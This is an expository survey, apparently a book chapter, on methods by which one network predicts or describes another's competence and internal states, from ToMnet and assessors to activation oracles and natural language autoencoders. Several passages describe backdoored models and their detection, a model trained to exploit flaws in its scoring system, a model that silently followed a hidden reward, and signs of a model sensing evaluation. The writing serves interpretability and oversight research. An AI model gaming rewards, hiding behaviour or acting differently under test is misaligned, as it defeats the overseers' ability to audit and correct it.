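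## What can one network learn about another from its record or its weights?

Minsky expected one part of a mind to learn about another mostly by watching it. A network might also learn about a target network from the target's weights, if it could interpret them. Neither method depends on the target's reports about itself, which are often unreliable. Most systems built for this purpose output a score, such as the probability that the target will succeed at a task, but a few describe in words what the target has learned.

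### Watching another network act

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet that predicts what other artificial agents will do. The agents moved around small grids that contained walls and coloured objects. ToMnet has three parts:

1. The character net converts each recording of an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers. The sum of these lists is a summary vector for that agent.
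2. The mental state net produces a second vector from the summary vector and what the agent has done so far in the current grid.
3. The prediction net combines both vectors with the current state of the grid and outputs, for example, the probability of each next move.

Training on many agents teaches ToMnet how agents generally behave, and the summary vector adds what is specific to one of them. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how strongly agents tended to favour one action. If an agent has moved left $k$ times in $n$ moves, the best estimate of its chance of moving left next is

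$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{k+\alpha}{n+5\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly every agent has one favourite action, so a single move to the left raises the estimate from 20% to 96%. With $\alpha = 3$, the same move raises it only to 25%. ToMnet learned to approximate these estimates from examples, without being given the formula.

In later experiments, the agents were also neural networks. Some were blind, some saw only a small area around them and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. When the researchers limited how much information the summary vector could hold, its numbers separated the three kinds of agent. They also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

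The researchers also adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. An agent saw the object it preferred but had to visit another square before collecting it. Sometimes the objects then swapped places. ToMnet received the whole grid, while the agent saw only the five-by-five area around it. ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head for the old location if the swap happened out of the agent's sight. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps, though its predictions were too imprecise about where the agent's field of view ended.

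ToMnet could report an agent's beliefs only after the researchers trained it on the agents' own belief reports, which are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls the work an important demonstration but cites later evidence that standard networks have a limited capacity to represent false beliefs explicitly.

An agent's field of view limits what it can do, so ToMnet learned something about competence from behaviour alone. But only the other parts of ToMnet could use the summary vector directly, so the researchers had to plot the vectors of many agents to find out what the numbers represented.

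### Predicting success from past results

An *assessor* is a model that predicts how well another system will do on a task before the system attempts it. According to *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 and discussed training assessors on a system's test results. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes an assessor as a mapping from a description of the system, $\pi$, and a task, $\mu$, to a probability for each possible score $r$:

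$$(\pi, \mu) \mapsto P(r \mid \pi, \mu).$$

The generalized correctness models of Xiao and colleagues closely resemble assessors, although the best of them also read the target's answer. An assessor in the strict sense does not need the answer, so it can make its prediction without running the target. *100 instances is all you need* cites an experiment in which a small model predicted almost half of a much larger model's failures. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites another, on more than 100 tasks, in which assessors predicted language models' success better than the models' own confidence did.

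Most assessors output a probability without a reason. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to supply a reason by rating each task on 18 scales, each measuring how much the task demands of one kind of ability or knowledge. The scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of social science, according to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of them. GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. A system's results on the rated tasks then give its ability profile, which shows how much of each demand it can handle.

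The assessor in *General Scales* is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. It predicted success better than both a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion weights and a classifier based on the words of the task, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data.

People or other programs can reason with an ability profile. If the history model usually succeeds on questions rated 3 for social-science knowledge and fails on those rated 4, it will probably fail on an economics question rated 4, even if nobody has tested it on economics. But the scales are broad. If a question about Napoleon and one about the Hanseatic League have the same ratings, the assessor must give them the same chance of success, so it will miss a weakness in only one of those topics.

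### Using a second model's surprise

Assessors need a record of marked answers. Gorbett and Jana's method needs only the target's answer and a second model to read it. If the answer to a question $x$ consists of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $p_v$ is the probability that the second model gives each token, the *cross-model perplexity* is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

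In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941. Suppose the second model splits "1942" into two tokens, "194" and "2", and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.04. The perplexity is then $1/\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.04} \approx 5.3$, and a high value like this suggests an error. If the model gives the final "1" of "1941" a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the correct answer is only about 1.1.

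The method is most useful when the target is confidently wrong. On MMLU, one OLMo model's own uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while perplexity from a Qwen model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.90. Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right worked much less well. Across pairs of models that differed clearly in accuracy, asking directly had an average AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU, compared with 0.75 for perplexity.

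The second model can't detect a mistake that it would also make. When Qwen read a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Unusual wording can also raise an answer's perplexity. For school mathematics, letting the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers is more accurate (0.90 against 0.62) but takes more compute. Neither method describes in general what the first model can do.

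### Predicting performance from weights

The simplest way to learn about a network from its weights is to predict its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) does this for 120,000 image classifiers. A predictor given only simple statistics of each network's weights explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. It could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to train the predictor.

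Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, applied the idea to *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of changing a whole model. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA.$$

Many pairs of matrices give the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both give 6, so two adapters can contain different numbers and have the same effect. W2T first converts every adapter to a standard form that depends only on the product, $\Delta W$, then trains a network on the result.

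W2T's predictions of how accurately adapters for a Llama model would answer school science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their actual accuracy. It was less consistent at identifying an adapter's training data. For image generators, it identified attributes of the faces in the training data with an AUROC of 0.90, but for language models, it identified the emotions in the training text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

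Someone looking for a model that recognises dogs needs to know which things each network can recognise, not just how well it scores. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for such a model. Although the subtitle mentions searching "from weights", the method runs each classifier on a fixed set of images and records how strongly each of its outputs responds. A separate model that relates images to text estimates how an output for "dog" should respond to the same images, and the search returns the closest match.

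The researchers tested the search on 1,500 classifiers with more than 85,000 outputs in total. The first result was right 44% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random choice. On 71 classifiers from a public website, it was right 34% of the time. The search finds classifiers that have an output for dogs, but it does not measure how reliably they recognise dogs.

### Describing what a network has learned

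In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out that predicting a number from a network's weights is much easier than describing what the network has learned. They trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks, such as whether a network had inactive units. The networks used for training had harmless faults, and the researchers then tested whether the model's answers also revealed *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

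The model's answers distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. A detector based on hand-picked statistics did slightly better on the kind it suited but fell below chance on the faintest kind. However, the networks had only about 2,000 weights, and the model chose its answers from a short fixed list.

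In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a different method to get free-form descriptions. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a language model, each to keep mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only after being given a secret code. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made the copy name its topic. On 100 new copies, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. A separate model that guessed the topic from each copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

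The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not just learned to recognise one kind of trigger. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories a model had learned, and vice versa.

With this method, the fine-tuned model has to run and describe itself. *LoRAcles* (2026) introduces language models that instead take another model's adapter weights as input. According to the model card for *LoRAcle*, a version based on a Qwen coding model, the method compresses the weight changes into a series of vectors and inserts them into the reading model's activations. The reading model then answers questions about the weight changes without anyone running the fine-tuned model.

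*LoRAcles* trained up to 100,000 adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the readers to answer questions about those documents. The readers achieved the best results so far on a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, and could sometimes describe what kind of input triggers a backdoor. But they often invent details, and currently report only the most prominent changes. A reader might therefore identify an adapter trained only on medieval history but miss a small weakness on questions about the Hanseatic League.

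The table compares what these methods need and produce.

| Method | What it needs | Output | Could another system reason with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Recordings of the target and many other agents | Predicted actions | Only about those actions |
| Assessor | Marked results | Probability of success | Only about that task |
| Ability profile | Marked results on rated tasks | Level on each of 18 scales | Yes, in broad terms |
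| Cross-model perplexity | The target's answer and a second model | Score for that answer | Only about that answer |
| W2T | Adapters with known properties | Accuracy or labels | To a limited extent |
| Classifier search | The target's responses to fixed images | Matching categories | To a limited extent |
| Weight Oracles | Small networks with known faults | Short answers from a list | To a limited extent |
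| Goel and colleagues' adapter | Fine-tuned copies with known topics | Text | Yes, about what the model learned |
| *LoRAcles* | Adapters with known training documents | Text | Yes, about what the model learned |

A description of what a model learned, such as "This model learned about medieval treaties," does not include how often the model succeeds. An ability profile comes closer to a usable description of competence, but someone has to test the model first.

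### Reading raw weights without special training

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could often identify what a small network did from the network's weights, given as plain text. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra had no special training for this. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the main experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). In all 12 attempts, Astra correctly identified the game that a network played. When the researchers shuffled the weights, it did no better than chance.

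Much of the information was in the first layer, whose weights show where objects appear on the board. A person can see this pattern in a simple heatmap. The researchers therefore trained networks on new games. In one, the player had to hit moles that popped out of nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. When a network had learned to use only six holes, Astra identified exactly those six.

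Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with a network whose every weight Astra had chosen. Without running the network, each translated it into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. This refutes the claim that no other system can use the knowledge in a network's weights. But this network was unusually easy to read because only 4% of its weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained on the game in the ordinary way used nearly all of its weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also reports that as tasks got harder, Astra's success rate stayed at 100% with constructed weights but fell with learned ones. Both results fit Minsky's view that distributed knowledge is harder to analyse.

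Models can also fall back on guesses. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which language each of three small text models had learned from. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. But it correctly identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

### Do the weights add anything?

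An observer that can run a network as often as it likes may not need the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this with networks that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. They planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6, and asked Astra to find it. With only the weights as text, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts on networks with up to 38,401 weights, including 12 attempts in which it could obtain the network's predictions but not its weights.

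These networks had only 20 inputs, so Astra could explore their behaviour thoroughly. Nobody can do this with a large language model, and ordinary tests will almost never trigger a behaviour that depends on a secret code. When Goel and colleagues put the code before each of the 20 questions, the replies revealed the topic about as well as their adapter did, but the adapter worked without the code.

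Detecting a backdoor can be easier than explaining it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain word. Astra identified the backdoored model in all 10 attempts when the poisoned examples appeared throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they appeared only at the end. It never found the word or described what the model would do.

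## Can one network put another's internal states into words?

While the history model processes a question about a Hanseatic treaty, its activations may encode the treaty's date, or signs that the model can't retrieve it. A probe can test the activations only for a property that a researcher chose in advance. An explainer model takes the activations as input and describes them in words, so its description can include properties that nobody thought to look for.

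### Using the target as its own explainer

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, and Chen and colleagues introduced a similar method called SelfIE. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves the activation at one token. The researcher then runs a copy of the model on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of the copy's activations with the saved one. The text the copy writes next is treated as a description of the saved activation.

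A copy of the target network can describe the target's activations without any training because it already processes activations of the same form. A model from another family first needs a mapping from the target's activations to its own.

The method is unreliable, though. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using Llama-3.1-8B and six kinds of simple fact, such as a country's currency. They followed the usual procedure of inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting a success if any output contained the answer, but average accuracy was still only 38%. When they used one fixed layer for saving the activation and one for inserting it, accuracy ranged from 4% to 22%.

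### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Also in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language. They collected activations from conversations in which the assistant had special instructions, for example to talk like a pirate, and paired them with questions that the instructions answered, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They then fine-tuned a model to answer these questions from the activations. In the test on simple facts, an explainer trained this way averaged 64%.

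Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer questions about almost anything. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an added LoRA adapter, and it works as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and save its activations at one or more tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains the number of the layer they came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question.
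3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved activation, the addition is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Suppose the oracle's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the saved one is (0, 20). The formula rescales the saved activation to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to the oracle's, giving (3, 9). Only the direction of the saved activation affects the result, so the oracle can read activations of very different sizes. The researchers add the rescaled activation to the oracle's own instead of replacing it, because replacement made activations grow far too large during training.

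They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering the LatentQA questions about an assistant's instructions;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

The last task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text. Oracles trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

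All these tasks concern the text the target is reading. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could report something the target had learned that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for interpreting activations. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

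In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden constraint on its answers. The oracle identified the constraint in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. This is weaker evidence about learned knowledge, because the prompt contained the constraint in an encoded form that the model had learned to decode. On one of the three tests with hidden information, clever prompting of the target worked better than the oracle, even though the oracle had access to the target's activations.

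### Descriptions that another network can turn back into activations

Researchers rarely know what an activation contains, so questions with known answers are hard to collect. *Natural language autoencoders* don't need such questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the target model together. The *verbalizer* writes a description of an activation, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information.

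For an activation $h$ and a description $z$ written by the verbalizer, the two copies learn to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}.$$

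Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the reconstructions and the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by fine-tuning both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

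The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries may still have introduced a bias, because the researchers had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A verbalizer trained on them learns from the start to write as if describing thoughts.

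### Editing the description to change the behaviour

A description could be plausible without matching anything that affects the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

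The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results. To steer the target, they scaled this difference to a chosen strength and added it to the target's activation at the end of the first line. When the strength was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd or incomplete. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

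However, adding a vector for "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit didn't name any particular answer. The model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

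### Invented details

The verbalizer often confabulates. For the couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

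The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. This may be because a false detail can still convey the right theme. If the verbalizer names the wrong Korean king, its description still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean history. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that each sentence of the description is true.

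Researchers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text, but for claims about what the model was "thinking", they can only test whether the claims change when they should. For example, the verbalizer sometimes indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although the model hadn't written this. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports such signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs also generally became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions vary with something in the model, but not that the model suspected a test on exactly 26% of the benchmark problems.

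### Whose knowledge is in the description?

An explainer is a language model with its own knowledge. If it receives an activation from a question about France and answers that the currency is the euro, it may have recognised only "France" in the activation and supplied the currency itself. In that case, the correct answer would not show whether the target knows the currency.

Millicent Li and colleagues tested this objection by giving Llama-3.1-8B the original text and the question, without any activations. It averaged 64% on the six kinds of fact, the same as the trained explainer. With a Ministral model, the text alone did better than the explainer, by 68% to 61%. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained explainer's on most of the six tests. An explainer could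 therefore do well on these tests just by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

To test the explainer on facts that only the target had learned, the researchers then fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, people's attributes fitted their names; for example, someone with a typical Brazilian name came from Brazil. The trained explainer named the right country for 72% of these people. When the researchers shuffled the attributes before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%, and the explainer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, accuracy was 0%.

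In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the made-up facts to the explainer but not to the target. A faithful explainer should have found none of these facts in the target's activations, but this one gave the made-up favourite food in 45% of cases. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain only part of this.

Oracles may also have failed on facts that only the target had learned because the target had not yet retrieved them. When a target has processed only a person's name, its activations may not yet contain that person's favourite drink. Karvonen and colleagues also found that fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about such people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the knowledge was fragile. In their version of the test, the accuracy of oracles for three open models rose from about 5% before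 training to about 14% after it. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles had not learned the biographies, so the gain suggests they read some of the facts from the target.

The secret-word test provides a stronger control because an oracle receives the same prompts for all 20 words, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. Without activations, its answers could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles they tested were right about 22% to 43% of the time when answering freely. Explainers can therefore report something the target has learned, even though they often fill gaps with their own knowledge.

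The objection is weaker when the explainer starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, agents with the verbalizer succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The verbalizer started from the altered model's weights, so some knowledge of the flaws may have come from the verbalizer itself. This may not matter to an investigator who only wants to find out what the model has learned, since the copy learned it too, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the verbalizer read this knowledge from a particular activation.

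### Does a model explain itself best?

If a copy of a model is good at explaining that model's internal states, the model might have privileged access to its own states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this idea among the field's core hypotheses. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what each direction found by a sparse autoencoder in Llama's activations responds to. For a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

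They scored descriptions of new directions by similarity to reference descriptions. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, by measuring how well each description predicted where the target would respond. In the table, 100 is a perfect score.

| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
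| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained mapping at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target's copy did better than Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so general ability can't explain the result. On whole activations, even an untrained copy beat both. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did as well as the copy, and the version trained as an assistant came close. Llama-3.1-8B therefore had no advantage of its own by the strict standard of Song and colleagues, who compared models with near-copies.

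The target's copy may have an advantage because its activations are arranged in the same way as the target's. The 70-billion-weight model received the target's activations through a mapping. Training this mapping in advance to match the two models' activations raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. A better mapping might reduce the gap further. The copy's advantage would then come from already having an arrangement that another model could learn to interpret.

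Sharing this arrangement is still useful when there are few descriptions to train on, which matters because they take a lot of resources to collect. With 0.8% of the training data, the target's copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores across the tests, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

Belinda Li and colleagues also trained models to predict what would happen if someone interfered with Qwen3-8B. In one task, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question ending in a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. The copy of Qwen was completely right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. This time the researchers did not include a close relative of Qwen as an explainer. The copy could also have answered the question itself without the hint, much as the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments may have simulated themselves.

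### Does the explainer know when it is right?

Activation oracles often guess, and their answers don't show when they are guessing. Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods of assigning a confidence to an oracle's answer in the secret-word test. They used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights and 6,000 answers for each method and oracle. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles.

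| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of the answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Its probability for the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Its probability for the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Its probabilities for the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

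The oracles' written confidence numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the largest Qwen oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. But the probabilities that the same oracles gave to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", did help. The oracles therefore had some information about their own success that their written numbers did not convey, as researchers have also found in ordinary language models.

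Scoring the 20 possible words directly also made the answers more accurate. Most wrong answers in free text named none of the 20 words, because the oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still had the highest probability among the 20. The oracle had therefore extracted more information from the activations than its written answer showed.

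This method requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. The safest substitute that needs no list is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Without any labeled examples, its highest calibration error was lower than that of any other method for free-text answers. But agreement only measures how consistent an oracle is, so an oracle that repeatedly makes the same mistake would still receive high confidence.

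Generic answers are also a problem outside this test. According to Torrielli and colleagues, Jakkli and colleagues found in 2026 that about half of one oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too vague to check.

### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the language long before the model began writing in it, and suggested that the model represented the user as a foreigner. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such examples. The descriptions were useful because they led to a hypothesis that the researchers could check against the training data.

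The method takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They advise users to look for repeated themes and to confirm important findings by other means.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms and towards more immediate safety work. One reason was a concern that, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only their output will catch fewer problems. Lindsey wrote that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. The team also needed to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour,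 which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### How far this answers Minsky

Explainers are further counterexamples to Minsky's claim that no other system can use the knowledge in a network. In the auditing experiment, one model turned a second model's activations into sentences, and a third used those sentences to reason about the second model's hidden motive. In the secret-word test, oracles named words that the targets had learned but never output.

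However, these results support a weaker version of his view. An explainer can access only the knowledge that the target is using on the current prompt. The history model's activations during a question about Napoleon may contain nothing about the Hanseatic League, so a description of them will not mention it. To survey what the model knows, someone must first think of prompts that bring the knowledge out.

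The best explainers are copies of the target or closely related networks, and are just as opaque. Minsky warned that an exact model of a network would be as hard to reason about as the network itself. Explainers partly avoid this problem because they produce short text, which other systems can reason about without understanding the network that wrote it. But because the explainer is opaque, it is hard to tell whether a sentence came from the target's activation or from the explainer's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that their descriptions cover what an activation contains at one point, not the procedure that produced it.

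### Does describing a state describe a competence?

In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. An observer could learn from the descriptions that the model had its own answer, but not how often such answers are right, which they would need to know to decide whether to trust the model over the tool.

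Competence is a success rate over many tasks, so no single state can contain it the way it might contain a date. A state could contain a belief about competence, such as "I am usually bad at treaties", and an explainer could report that belief accurately even if the belief were false.

Descriptions of many states could still help to measure competence. Suppose an explainer reads the history model's activations on 100 questions and describes the model as unsure on 30 of them. If the model gets 24 of those wrong and only 6 of the other 70, the description "unsure" predicts failure well. Someone could then use the descriptions to say which questions the model struggles with, and perhaps why. However, they would still have to mark the answers to get the failure rates of 80% and 9%.

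Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. Their oracle could identify invented facts in a model's answer from the activation at a single token, but prompting a model to look for them also worked well. A fuller experiment would compare an explainer's descriptions with a probe on the same activations and with an outsider given only the questions. If the descriptions predicted failures that the outsider missed, the explainer would be describing some of the private information that Ashuach and colleagues' probes seem to detect.

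## What architectures have been proposed to give networks self-knowledge?

Researchers attach explainer models to finished networks. Other researchers have tried to design systems with a built-in monitor, where one part tracks another and can act on the results. The designs differ in what the monitor observes, what form it takes, what signal it is trained on and what it can change.

### Monitoring and control

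In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a two-level scheme for human memory that many later designs resemble. The *object level* performs the task, such as memorising or recalling a date. The *meta level* contains a simplified model of the object level. They call the flow of information up to the meta level *monitoring* and the flow of instructions down to the object level *control*.

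A student preparing for a history exam both monitors and controls their learning. Monitoring includes judging how hard a chapter will be, how well they have learned it, whether they would recognise a forgotten name on a list, and how likely an answer is to be right. Control includes spending longer on some chapters and giving up the search for a name. A student could monitor perfectly and still fail if they knew that they were weak on the Hanseatic League but reread the chapter on Napoleon instead.

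Most experiments on language models' self-knowledge cover only the monitoring half of Nelson and Narens's scheme. P(IK) resembles a person's feeling of knowing an answer that has not yet come to mind, and P(True) resembles confidence in an answer already given, but neither measure changes what the model does next. The scheme doesn't specify how the meta level gets its model of the object level, so anyone who builds such a network has to decide that.

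### A second brain that watches the first

In the *B-BRAINS* section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, while the B-brain's connect only to the A-brain, so B can sense and influence what happens inside A. B makes A do something different when A keeps repeating itself, and take a broader view when A is lost in detail. B can also supervise how A learns.

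B doesn't need information about A's subject. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without knowing the details of the client's trade. His student Push Singh points out in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) that any problem-solving method that involves search can loop or meander, so a detector for these faults should work in many subjects. A B-brain attached to the history model could detect that the model had looked up the same treaty three times, even if the B-brain had no information about treaties.

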